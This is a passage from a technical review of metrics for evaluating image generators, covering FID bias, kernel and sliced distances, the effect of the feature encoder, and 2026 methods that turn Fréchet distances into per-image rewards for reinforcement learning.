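Expanding this gives a term $-2s\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is not a polynomial in $p$, so the two cannot agree for every $p$. Corrections such as FID∞ can make the difference very small, which is why Chong and Forsyth call their estimate "effectively" unbiased.

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this obstacle because it contains only average similarities between pairs of images. For $m$ generated images $x_i$, $n$ real images $y_j$ and a kernel $k$, the unbiased estimator is

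$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out the pairs of an image with itself. Those pairs would inflate the score, since an image is more similar to itself than to a typical other image. If the kernel is the dot product, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the means, and leaving out the self-pairs removes exactly the $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ that sampling error adds to the first term of the FID.

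The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses this estimator with the cubic kernel $k(x,y)=(x^\top y/d+1)^3$. The estimate is correct on average at any sample size of two or more. Individual estimates can still be far off, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers adopted the KID because of its relatively high variance. The cubic kernel also compares only the first three moments, so different distributions can have a KID of zero.

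Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, changed both the kernel and the encoder. Their score, CMMD, applies the same estimator to CLIP features with the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=10,$$

and multiplies the result by 1,000 for readability. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

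They compared the Fréchet distance and the MMD using points in a plane. The reference was a single round Gaussian cloud, and the comparison set was four clouds that moved further apart while their overall mean and covariance stayed the same. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero throughout, and so did FID∞, because extrapolation corrects only for the finite sample. The MMD rose from 0 to 244.9.

Jayasumana and colleagues then varied the number of images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The FID needed more than 20,000 images to settle, whereas CMMD gave consistent values even for small sets. CMMD was also faster to compute. With 30,000 images and 2,048 features, the MMD took 71 milliseconds and the Fréchet distance about 7 seconds, most of it for the matrix square root. The amount of computation for the MMD grows with the square of the number of images, but it uses matrix multiplications,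 which run very efficiently on modern chips.

### Sorting along random directions

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Monge Inception Distance, which compares whole distributions without a kernel by reducing the features to one dimension at a time. The metric projects every real and generated feature vector onto a random direction in feature space, which gives two lists of numbers of equal length. It then sorts both lists, pairs their values in order, and averages the squared differences. For example, the lists 4, 1, 2 and 3, 5, 1 give the sorted pairs (1, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), with an average squared difference of ⅔.

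MIND is the average over many directions (100 to 1,000 suffice), multiplied by $3d$ to put it on about the same scale as the FID. The true value, averaged over all directions, is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The sample estimate is still a plug-in estimate with a positive bias, because two random samples of real images do not produce identical sorted lists. However, it avoids the FID's difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix with millions of entries.

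On a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 samples, while the FID needed more than 10,000. Berthet and colleagues also tested whether scores could put five training checkpoints in the correct order, and how well they detected slight blur, faint squares and a few foreign images. MIND did about as well as an MMD in these tests. It is more accurate than the FID and, at 5,000 samples, over 100 times faster to compute. Its advantages over an MMD are mainly that it uses less memory and has no kernel width to choose.

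Berthet and colleagues also tried to manipulate the scores. They calculated 4,096 feature vectors, two for each of 2,048 directions, that with suitable weights have exactly the mean and covariance of the real data. Then they took 4,096 copies of one image and imperceptibly altered the pixels of each to move its features towards one of those vectors. The FID fell to 11% of its starting value, an MMD to 12% and MIND to 31%. MIND fell the least, but the attack was designed to match means and covariances, and one designed against MIND might lower it further.

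### Use inside a training loop

Training needs a new score at every update, usually from a batch of at most about a thousand images. That is too few for the corrected Fréchet distances as tested. The smallest subset for FID∞ and VALE had 5,000 images on ImageNet, and RTD needs a pilot sample several times larger than the number of features. Most of the time would go to generating images, since every estimator took two seconds or less on 50,000 of them. A reinforcement-learning method that can generate 10,000 new images for each score could use VALE, because a reward needs no gradient.

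FID∞ and VALE are weighted sums of Fréchet distances, so as losses they are differentiable wherever those distances are. Some of the weights are negative, so the two-point version rewards the generator for lowering the larger group's distance and raising the smaller group's distance. These effects balance on average, but each update is noisier than one from the plug-in score.

Kernel distances suit small batches best. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that, for a fixed encoder and under mild conditions, the gradient of the unbiased MMD estimator is unbiased. A batch of 64 images gives a noisy gradient, but the noise averages out over many updates, whereas the error from a biased gradient does not. Training can also skip comparing real images with each other. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) points out that dropping these comparisons changes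 the squared MMD only by a constant that depends on the real data, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

With a Gaussian kernel, a generated image whose features lie far from all others receives almost no gradient, because the kernel and its derivatives shrink exponentially with distance. Bińkowski and colleagues therefore preferred a kernel with heavier tails for training. Researchers had been training generators on an MMD since 2015, using pixels or the features of autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct images), but these early methods worked poorly on complex natural images.

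MIND takes little enough compute to use at every training step, and it is differentiable as long as no two projected values are tied. The gradient moves each projected value towards the value it is paired with after sorting. Sliced distances of this kind were already a popular objective for generative models when *Asymptotic Guarantees for Learning Generative Models with the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance* (2019) studied their theory. Berthet and colleagues tested MIND only for evaluation, and their recommended sample of 5,000 images is larger than a normal batch. With fewer images, MIND's bias grows, and its gradient is also biased.

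Every estimator here except MIND can give negative values. For a perfect generator, the KID and CMMD must average zero, so some of their estimates must be negative. Negative values are harmless in a reward that the method compares with a group average. They are also harmless in a loss, because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. They do matter if the training formula takes a logarithm or square root of the score, or divides by it. Replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias.

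### What remains after the bias is gone

An unbiased score can still fail to reflect image quality, because it depends on the images only through the encoder's features. The clearest evidence is a test by Jayasumana and colleagues with Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its images in steps. They compared the full model with a version whose refinement they stopped early to make its images worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters judged the pair of images.

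| Version of Muse | Preferred by raters | FID | FID∞ | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.5% | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
| Stopped early | 6.9% | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all four scores, so the FID ranked the worse model first. Extrapolation lowered both FIDs by about 1.2 and left the gap between them unchanged. The KID, which has no sample-size bias, also gave the wrong order. Only CMMD gave the same order as the raters. The test covers just one pair of models. CMMD also differs from the KID in both its kernel and its encoder, so the test cannot show how much each change contributed. It does rule out sample-size bias as the explanation for the FID's incorrect ranking.

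In a second experiment, Jayasumana and colleagues converted pictures from Muse into the discrete codes of VQGAN, an image-compression network, replaced some codes at random and decoded the result. This damages pictures differently from blur or pixel noise. With a fifth of the codes replaced, the pictures were visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD correctly worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Over Muse's successive refinement steps, the pictures visibly improved and so did CMMD, but FID and FID∞ worsened.

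*M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, notes that CLIP learned from natural images and lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy and signs of disease. CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings, can therefore miss serious errors in medical scans, however many images it is computed from.

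## How the feature extractor changes the score

A Fréchet distance detects a difference between two sets of images only if the encoder turns it into a difference between the means or covariances of their features. Changing the encoder therefore changes which differences the score detects. It also changes how many images are needed to estimate the means and covariances accurately.

### Feature dimension and eigenvalue spread

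If an encoder's features increase from 1,024 to 2,048 while their total variance stays the same, the sample-size bias doubles when the variance is equal in every direction. If the eigenvalues instead fall as $1/i^2$, the bias rises by only about 8%, because the added directions have almost no variance. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of images needed without knowing how evenly the variance is spread.

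Rescaling the features changes the distance and its bias in the same proportion, so the number of images needed for a given relative accuracy stays the same. The larger bias that Chen and colleagues measured on DINOv2 features therefore does not by itself show that DINOv2 needs more images than Inception. That depends on how large the bias is relative to the differences between generators in the same feature space.

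*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that, with Inception features, the FID clearly separated a diffusion model's pictures from real ImageNet photographs only when it used more than about 2,000 images, which is roughly the number of Inception features. Borji reports that encoders trained without labels often make the FID usable with fewer images.

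### Features that follow ImageNet classes

In Inception, a single linear layer turns the features used by the FID into scores for ImageNet's classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined how this affects the FID for pictures of other things, such as the human faces in the FFHQ collection. The researchers added one generated face picture at a time to a set of 49,999 and calculated which parts of the picture affected the FID most. They were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, so Inception responds to other things in the picture that resemble ImageNet classes, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

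They then tested how far they could lower the FID without changing the generator. They produced 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each face a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They drew 50,000 of these faces at random, using the weights as probabilities. The table shows the Fréchet distance on four encoders for this selection and for an ordinary random sample.

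| Encoder | Training | Random sample | Selected sample | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | ImageNet images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The selected faces looked no better, although a 66% fall in FID should be easy to see. Faces with high and low weights had visible flaws about equally often. The fall was large for the two networks trained on ImageNet labels and small for the others, which suggests that the selection mainly matched class statistics. A further test supports this, since matching only the most likely class of each image lowered the FID by 11%, while matching each image's several most likely classes achieved most of the full reduction.

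The Kernel Inception Distance fell by 88% on the same selection, although the weights had not been optimised for that metric. Replacing the Fréchet formula with a kernel therefore gives no protection if the features stay the same.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at about the same FID and similar variety, and found that Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better when the distance was computed from CLIP features. The pretrained discriminator probably led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs, which improves FID.

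### Which encoders agree with people

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison of encoders with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, trained on four collections of photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. The researchers measured each model's realism by how often participants misjudged its images.

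No common score computed on Inception features correlated strongly with these error rates on the three collections of larger images. The FID correlated strongly with them only on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every collection except faces, where they matched GANs, yet the FID tended to rank GANs higher.

Diffusion models might have had worse FIDs because their images were less varied, which people looking at single images would not notice. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring the variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the real data's variety less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. Stein and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that people mistake unusual photographs for fakes.

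Changing the encoder made much more difference than changing the formula. The Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version FID∞ and the kernel distance ranked the models almost identically when they used the same encoder. The Fréchet distance matched human judgements far better with features from DINOv2, a large CLIP model or MAE (a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images) than with Inception features. Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2, partly because it responds to an image's whole layout as well as its main objects.

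A newer network, or one trained without labels, is not necessarily a better feature extractor. ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on about 22,000 classes, concentrated on single objects much as Inception does. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that scores based on features from SimCLRv2, which learned without labels, show almost no correlation with human judgements, and it still finds a strong dependence on the encoder.

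The recommended encoder also changes how the score balances quality and variety. Stein and colleagues tested the diffusion model DiT with strong guidance, which makes each picture more typical of its class but reduces variety. The images within a class were visibly more alike. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was worse than with weak guidance, but still very good compared with other models. A generator trained on this distance may therefore lose some variety without much penalty.

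### Ratios instead of raw distances

Raw Fréchet distances are not comparable across encoders, and sometimes not even across versions of the same one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 generator at 5.30 with the TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 and at 3.69 with the PyTorch version, which has different weights. Parmar and colleagues, whose work Borji summarises, found that the resizing functions in common software libraries also distort images enough to change the FID considerably.

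To compare results across encoders, Yang and colleagues divide each distance by the distance that real photographs get in the same feature space. ImageNet has a training set $\mathcal T$ and a separate validation set $\mathcal V$ of 50,000 photographs. For generated images $\mathcal G$ and an encoder $\phi$, the Fréchet distance ratio is

$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi}(\mathcal G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\mathcal G,\mathcal T)}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\mathcal V,\mathcal T)}.$$

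The validation photographs score exactly 1, and a generator with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the training set as they are. Changing the scale of the features has no effect on the ratio. FDr6 is the plain average of the ratios for six encoders:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6(\mathcal G)=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(\mathcal G).$$

The next table lists the six encoders and the raw distance of the validation photographs on each. The last two columns give the ratios for two generators with almost the same FID. REG, a diffusion model, has an FID of 1.54, and Drift-L, which produces an image in one step, has an FID of 1.53.

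| Encoder | Features | Training | Validation distance | FDr, REG | FDr, Drift-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | Class labels | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1,024 | Hidden image parts, then labels | 56.87 | 1.14 | 2.03 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | Images without labels | 14.19 | 3.45 | 10.35 |
| MAE | 1,024 | Hidden image parts | 0.04 | 3.02 | 6.51 |
| SigLIP2 | 1,152 | Images with text | 0.60 | 8.42 | 24.12 |
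| CLIP | 1,024 | Images with text | 5.60 | 10.86 | 21.59 |
| **Average (FDr6)** | | | | **4.64** | **10.92** |

Raw distances for the same photographs differ by a factor of more than 1,000 across feature extractors, so their average would mostly reflect ConvNeXt. The ratios show a large gap between two generators with equal FID. Part of that gap may come from REG's training, which used features from a pretrained encoder. Such training could lower distances in similar feature spaces more than it improves the pictures.

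The six encoders also have unequal influence on the average. SigLIP2 and CLIP produce the largest ratios, which make up about 70% of the total for both generators. FDr6 is therefore weighted towards encoders trained on images with text, and an improvement on Inception or ConvNeXt barely affects it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of encoders and that every ratio still uses only means and covariances. They present FDr6 as more robust than the FID, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

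### Real photographs with a worse FID than generated images

The validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. When Yang and colleagues evaluated published generators with the same procedure, about a dozen scored lower, the lowest at 1.01, although none had used the FID as a loss. If the FID measured realism, these generators' images would be more realistic than photographs.

People's preferences did not match the FID ranking in a separate test, where 17 participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids. Some pairs compared generated pictures with validation photographs of the same class. The generator that did best against the photographs had an FID of 0.77, less than half the photographs' FID, but people preferred the photographs more often.

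Generators can score better than real validation photographs because the FID compares images with the mean and covariance of the training set. The generators learned from that set, whereas the validation photographs are a different sample. Sampling error also raises the photographs' score of 1.68. If their bias is similar to the 0.63 that Chen and colleagues measured for generated ImageNet pictures, it accounts for more than a third of that score. The rest probably reflects small differences between the two sets of photographs. By the same reasoning, 50,000 photographs drawn from the training set itself would score about 0.6. A generator can score between 0.6 and 1.68 by closely matching the training set's mean and covariance, even if people can easily tell its pictures from photographs.

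Most of the other encoders do not show this reversal. A few of the published generators also beat the validation photographs on ConvNeXt features, but no generator had a ratio below 2 on DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 or CLIP.

Sample-size bias also pulls these ratios towards 1, because it adds a similar amount to the numerator and the denominator. For example, an FID of 1.16 gives a ratio of 0.69, but subtracting 0.63 from both distances would lower the ratio to about 0.50. Dividing by the score of real images removes the scale of the features but not the bias.

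### Which directions make up the distance

An encoder may have thousands of features, and the Fréchet distance does not show which of them differ. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They start from the fact that it is the cost of moving one Gaussian onto another. Let $T(x)$ be the point to which the cheapest such movement takes a real feature vector $x$. The average of $\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2$ is then the Fréchet distance, and the part that belongs to a direction $w$ of length 1 is

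$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb E\left[\left(w^\top(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]=w^\top M w,\qquad M=\mathbb E\left[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^\top\right].$$

These parts add up to the whole distance for any full set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the natural choice because they put as much of the distance as possible into the first few directions.

In an earlier example, the real features had mean (3, 5) and variances 4 and 1, and the generated features had mean (3, 4) and variances 1 and 1. The smallest movement that turns the real distribution into the generated one halves each point's distance from 3 in the first feature and lowers the second feature by 1. Each feature contributes 1 to the total distance of 2, the first entirely because the spreads differ and the second entirely because the means differ.

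Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The FID was 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it, and the next two added only 3.8% and 2.5%. The top direction almost coincided with the difference between the two means, and that difference produced 85% of the direction's contribution.

To find out what the direction represented, they used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness or the number of objects. For each concept, they took the difference in average Inception features between the photographs at the two extremes, then fitted the top direction as a combination of these differences. Simplicity of composition contributed most to this combination. The generated pictures tended to show a single clear subject, while COCO photographs are more cluttered. DINOv2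 features gave a similar result, with 14% of the distance in the top direction.

The label is only approximate. The fitted combination had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the top direction on Inception features and 0.41 on DINOv2 features. The concept's own direction, measured without reference to $M$, accounted for 10.9% of the FID rather than 24%.

The decomposition helps explain why FID against COCO gets worse when Stable Diffusion takes more steps to produce each picture, even though ImageReward rises. Lee and Kim varied the number of steps from 15 to 50 and found that two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the top direction. With more steps, the pictures became simpler on average and moved further from COCO. Against two collections of face portraits, more steps moved the average towards the real images and the FID improved. The increase against COCO is therefore weak evidence that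 the pictures got worse. A generator trained on FID against COCO could also lower it by up to a fifth by shifting its average features along one direction, which would largely mean producing busier scenes.

In video, the choice of encoder affects how much flicker increases the measured distance. Lee and Kim blurred real clips with either the same blur on every frame or a new random blur on each frame, which adds flicker. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, the flickering clips were only 1.18 times as far from the originals as the steadily blurred ones at medium severity. With features from VideoMAE-v2, which learned mostly by filling in hidden parts of videos, they were 3.23 times as far. Most of the distance measured in the I3D space lay along directions linked to how single frames look.

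### A case from pathology

Researchers in digital pathology also use Fréchet distances, often with encoders trained on images of stained tissue. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared five such encoders with Inception. One test measured the distance between two halves of the same collection of breast-tissue images, each with 25,000 images. The distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the encoder, and it did not consistently increase with the number of features. Virchow2, with 1,280 features, gave the highest value, while Inception, with 2,048, gave 8.5.

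Bhat and colleagues use this value as a "floor" and divide other distances by it. Unlike the denominator in FDr, the floor is mostly sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows and the ratio rises. The ratio therefore shows how easily a difference can be detected at a given sample size, not how large it is. When they compared their own images with a public collection, three encoders gave ratios of 16 to 17 and the other three gave 7 to 8. They interpret the lower ratios as a learned insensitivity to differences between hospitals, but more sampling noise in those feature spaces would also lower them.

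The encoder also changed which of two tissue-image generators looked better. On Inception features, PixCell-256 was closer to the real images than CytoSyn, with a ratio of 1.96 against 2.14. On CONCH, an encoder trained on tissue images with captions, CytoSyn was well ahead, with 1.42 against 2.52. The other four specialised encoders also favoured CytoSyn, one only narrowly.

It is less clear which conclusion is right. Two pathologists ranked altered versions of tissue images by their similarity to the original, and their rankings agreed almost equally well with distances computed using Inception and two of the specialised encoders. However, that test used images altered by stain changes, blur and compression, not generated images.

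### Whether to keep the FID

The best argument for keeping the FID is that researchers have reported it since 2017, so they can compare a new model with old ones without regenerating the old models' images, provided that the sample size, software and resizing are the same. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) acknowledges the FID's faults but describes such scores as an essential, reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. The FID also became popular for good reasons, including its agreement with human inspection and its sensitivity to slight blurring and small artefacts, both of which Borji notes.

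Despite their criticisms, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID dependable for some purposes. A high FID reliably indicates failed training, and the score works well for tracking a single training run. When adjusting a model's settings improves its FID, the images usually improve too. In these cases the generators being compared are similar, so many of the encoder's peculiarities affect them equally.

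Stein and colleagues argue for replacing Inception in all image metrics. Their case is strongest for comparisons between different kinds of generator, where GANs have received better FIDs than diffusion models that people found more realistic. It is also strong for generators trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier, and for the best current ImageNet models, whose FIDs are already below that of real photographs. However, scores from a new encoder can't be compared with older results, and the encoder has its own weaknesses, which researchers have had less time to find.

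Reporting FID alongside distances computed with other encoders keeps results comparable with earlier work and avoids relying on Inception alone. For a claim that one architecture beats another, at least one of those encoders should have been trained without ImageNet labels, and a human comparison is better still.

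## Giving each image a share of the set's score

To use a Fréchet distance as a reward, researchers must work out how much each image contributed to it. They call this the credit-assignment problem. If all the images share one reward, their advantages are all zero, and comparing several sets helps very little. Suppose a laboratory generated many sets of 50,000 images and rewarded each image with the FID of its own set. Each image's reward would depend almost entirely on the other 49,999 images. If the images contribute independently and about equally, each explains only 1/50,000 of the variance in the reward.

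In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) conclude that ordinary policy-gradient methods work only with rewards for individual outputs. Three methods from 2026 get around this limit by rewarding each image according to how much the distance changes when it enters or leaves a large set.

### Replacing 50 images out of 5,000

Li and colleagues keep a reference set of 5,000 images from the model they are training, balanced across the ImageNet classes. They score new images by putting them into this set:

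1. Remove 50 images at random from the reference set.
2. Generate 50 new images of the same classes with the current model.
3. Compute the FID of the changed set and give its negative to all 50 new images as their reward.

If $\mathcal G$ is the reference set, $g_i$ the removed images, $g_i'$ the new ones and $\overline{\mathcal G}$ a set of real images as large as $\mathcal G$, the reward is

$$R(g_i') = -\mathrm{FID}\left[(\mathcal G\setminus g_i)\cup g_i',\ \overline{\mathcal G}\right].$$

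The classes have to match because a different mix of classes would change the FID even if the images were equally good.

Each update scores a batch of subsets this way, then subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. All the changed sets have 5,000 images and differ in only a few of them, so they have almost the same sample-size bias, and subtracting the mean removes most of it. The update uses only the top quarter of the new images by advantage, because training on all of them worked less well. Training therefore raises the probability of good subsets without directly lowering that of bad ones.

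The reference set has to be replaced regularly because the model changes during training. After testing alternatives, Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 reference images, 50 replacements and a new reference set every 10 updates.

An image's reward still depends on the 49 images generated with it and on the 50 that happened to be removed. Under the same assumptions as before, the image explains about 1/100 of the variance in its reward. This is a noisy signal, but it is 500 times the share an image explains with a shared FID-50K.

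Li and colleagues measured how much the FID varied within a single update. The standard deviation was 0.09% of the mean when they replaced 4 images, 0.28% with 50 and 0.37% with 100. They consider the noise from random replacement negligible because the reward varied by 4.67% over the run. That comparison is weak, because the variation over a run includes the model's improvement, while the advantages depend on differences between subsets within one update.

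They tested the method on SiT, a flow-matching generator trained on ImageNet. After 450 updates, the FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77 and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features from 230.39 to 164.88. The FID fluctuated during training. It was 6.56 after 50 updates, 7.12 after 100 and 6.04 after 500, so 5.77 is the best of the checkpoints they list. A simpler method, which fine-tunes the model only on its best-scoring samples, reached an FID of 6.98 and a DINOv2 distance of 183.75. Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning did not improve the results further.

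The best run took about 20 hours on 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. In a separate measurement on eight smaller GPUs, computing the FIDs took 8% of each update's time, and adjusting the model's weights took 72%.

### Using the same reward to merge models

During training, SiT adds fresh noise at every step of generation, as *Flow-GRPO* does. Users normally generate images without this noise because doing so is faster. Li and colleagues found that the FID hardly improved when they evaluated the trained model without the noise.

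They therefore also tried a version that needs no noise during generation. It takes eight copies of one model, saved at different points in its training, and averages their parameters with weights $w_1,\dots,w_8$:

$$M_{\text{merge}}=\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i M_i .$$

A small network proposes the merging weights, with some randomness. Each proposal gives a complete merged model, whose reward is the average of several subset-replacement scores. The policy gradient then updates only the small network. This largely avoids the problem of dividing credit among images, because one choice of weights determines every image in the set.

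On EDM2, a family of ImageNet diffusion models, the method lowered the FID from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size up. The starting scores were already strong, since they came from merged models whose weights EDM2's developers had chosen by an extensive search. The larger model's gain of 0.05 may be chance, since it is about as large as the standard deviation Chong and Forsyth found between repeated FID-50K scores of other generators.

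### Leaving out one image at a time

In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) give each image its own reward. They work with autoregressive generators, which produce an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model produces text.

Their distance ignores correlations between features. If $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ hold the mean and standard deviation of every real feature, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ those of the generated features, it is

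$$\mathrm{FID}_{\text{diag}}=\lVert \mu_r-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\lVert \sigma_r-\hat\sigma\rVert^2 .$$

The reward for image $j$ is this distance without the image minus the distance with it:

$$r_j=\mathrm{FID}_{\text{diag}}(\text{without } j)-\mathrm{FID}_{\text{diag}}(\text{with } j).$$

It is positive if removing the image makes the distance larger, which means that the image was helping.

For example, suppose a single feature has a real mean of 0 and a real standard deviation of 1, and four generated images have the values −1, 0, 1 and 4. The distance for all four is 1.76. Without the image at 4 it drops to 0.03, so that image gets a reward of −1.72. The images at −1, 0 and 1 get rewards of 1.51, 1.13 and 0.59. The image at −1 gets a higher reward than the image at 0, the real mean, because it does more to offset the outlier at 4. An image's reward therefore depends on both the image and the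 rest of the set.

A batch contains at most 144 images, so Baran and colleagues combine it with earlier ones in a moving average. They keep running values of each feature's mean and mean square, and at every update they mix in the new batch with weight $\alpha = 0.5$:

$$\mu^{(t+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,\mu^{(t)}+\alpha\,\hat\mu .$$

Each image's score comes from computing the updated averages with and without that image and comparing the two resulting distances. The newest batch has half of the total weight, the previous one a quarter, and so on. These averages are about as noisy as a plain average over three batches, or 432 images.

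That would be far too few samples to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features, but the diagonal distance needs only 2,048 means and 2,048 variances. Because it ignores correlations between features, it avoids the spurious ones that cause most of the sample-size bias, but it also cannot detect real errors in the correlations.

Baran and colleagues tested how much the correlations matter by reducing the Inception features to 128 combinations, few enough for a full covariance matrix. All of these runs also used two per-image rewards.

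| Features | Covariance | Time to compute the reward | Final FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Diagonal | 30 ms | 4.30 | 224.16 |
| 128 | Full | 550 ms | 4.13 | 209.45 |
| 2,048 | Diagonal | 30 ms | 3.83 | 215.90 |

Including the correlations lowered the final FID by 0.17, and using all 2,048 features without them lowered it by 0.47. These are single runs, so the smaller difference is uncertain. The test did not include a full covariance with 2,048 features. Computing that directly would require the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix for each of the 144 images at every update.

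With the leave-one-out reward alone, the FID of the generator LlamaGen-L fell from 4.64 to 3.97 in 600 updates. Adding a KL penalty gave a slightly worse 4.07. The Inception Score got worse, from 196.78 to 188.08, but it rose to 215.90 when Baran and colleagues added the two per-image rewards, which measure how well a picture matches its class name and human preferences. Computing the leave-one-out reward takes about 0.03 seconds of an update that lasts nearly a minute on one GPU.

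### The effect of an infinitesimal change

In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) use a derivative instead of removing images. They calculate how fast the FID changes when a tiny share of the generated distribution moves to one image's features. Statisticians call this rate an influence function, and the reward, FIDgrad, is its negative.

Let $q$ be the distribution of generated features, with mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, and let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe the real features. Take a share $\varepsilon$ of $q$ and put it at the feature vector $z$. With $u=z-\mu_g$ and a very small $\varepsilon$, the mean and covariance become

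$$\mu_g+\varepsilon u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_g+\varepsilon\left(uu^\top-\Sigma_g\right).$$

The mean moves towards $z$. The covariance grows in the direction of $z$ if $z$ is far from the mean. It shrinks slightly in other directions because the rest of the distribution has lost some weight.

The parts of the FID formula then change at these rates:

- The squared distance between the means changes by $2(\mu_g-\mu_r)^\top u$.
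- The trace of the generated covariance changes by $u^\top u-\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_g)$.
- The term with the square root changes by $-u^\top B u+\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_g)$, where $B=P\,(P\,\Sigma_g\,P)^{-1/2}\,P$ and $P$ is the matrix square root of $\Sigma_r$.

The last rate follows from the rule that a small change $dM$ in a matrix $M$ changes $\mathrm{tr}(M^{1/2})$ by $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1/2}\,dM)$. Adding the three rates and reversing the sign gives the reward:

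$$r(z)=-2(\mu_g-\mu_r)^\top u-u^\top(I-B)u+\mathrm{tr}\left[(I-B)\Sigma_g\right].$$

The first term concerns the mean and is positive for an image that lies on the same side of the generated mean as the real mean. The second term concerns the covariance. The matrix $B$ stretches the generated distribution so that its covariance matches the real one. For a single feature, $B$ is $\sigma_r/\sigma_g$. The term rewards images far from the generated mean if the generator varies too little ($B > 1$) and penalises them if it varies too much ($B < 1$). The last term is the same for every image and makes the average reward zero.

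In the earlier example with two uncorrelated features, the real images had mean (3, 5) and variances 4 and 1, and the generated ones had mean (3, 4) and variances 1 and 1. The distance was 2. Here $B$ has diagonal entries 2 and 1, and the reward is

$$r(z)=2u_2+u_1^2-1,\qquad u_1=z_1-3,\quad u_2=z_2-4 .$$

An image at the generator's mean, (3, 4), gets −1. An image at the real mean, (3, 5), gets 1. An image at (6, 5) gets 10, because it moves the mean of the second feature toward the real one and adds variance to the first, where the generator has too little. If this image made up a thousandth of the set, the formula predicts that the distance would fall from 2 to 1.990, and an exact calculation gives 1.99006.

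The reward can also favour images that are unlike any real image. An image at (13, 4) gets a reward of 99, although its first feature is five standard deviations from the real mean. FIDgrad rewards images for adding what the generated set lacks, and a few extreme images can add much of the missing variance. Once the generated variance exceeds the real variance, $B$ drops below 1 and the formula starts to penalise such images.

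The influence function suits policy gradients because of a simple identity. If $q_\theta$ is the distribution of features from a model with weights $\theta$, then

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{FID}(q_\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q_\theta}\left[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(z)\right].$$

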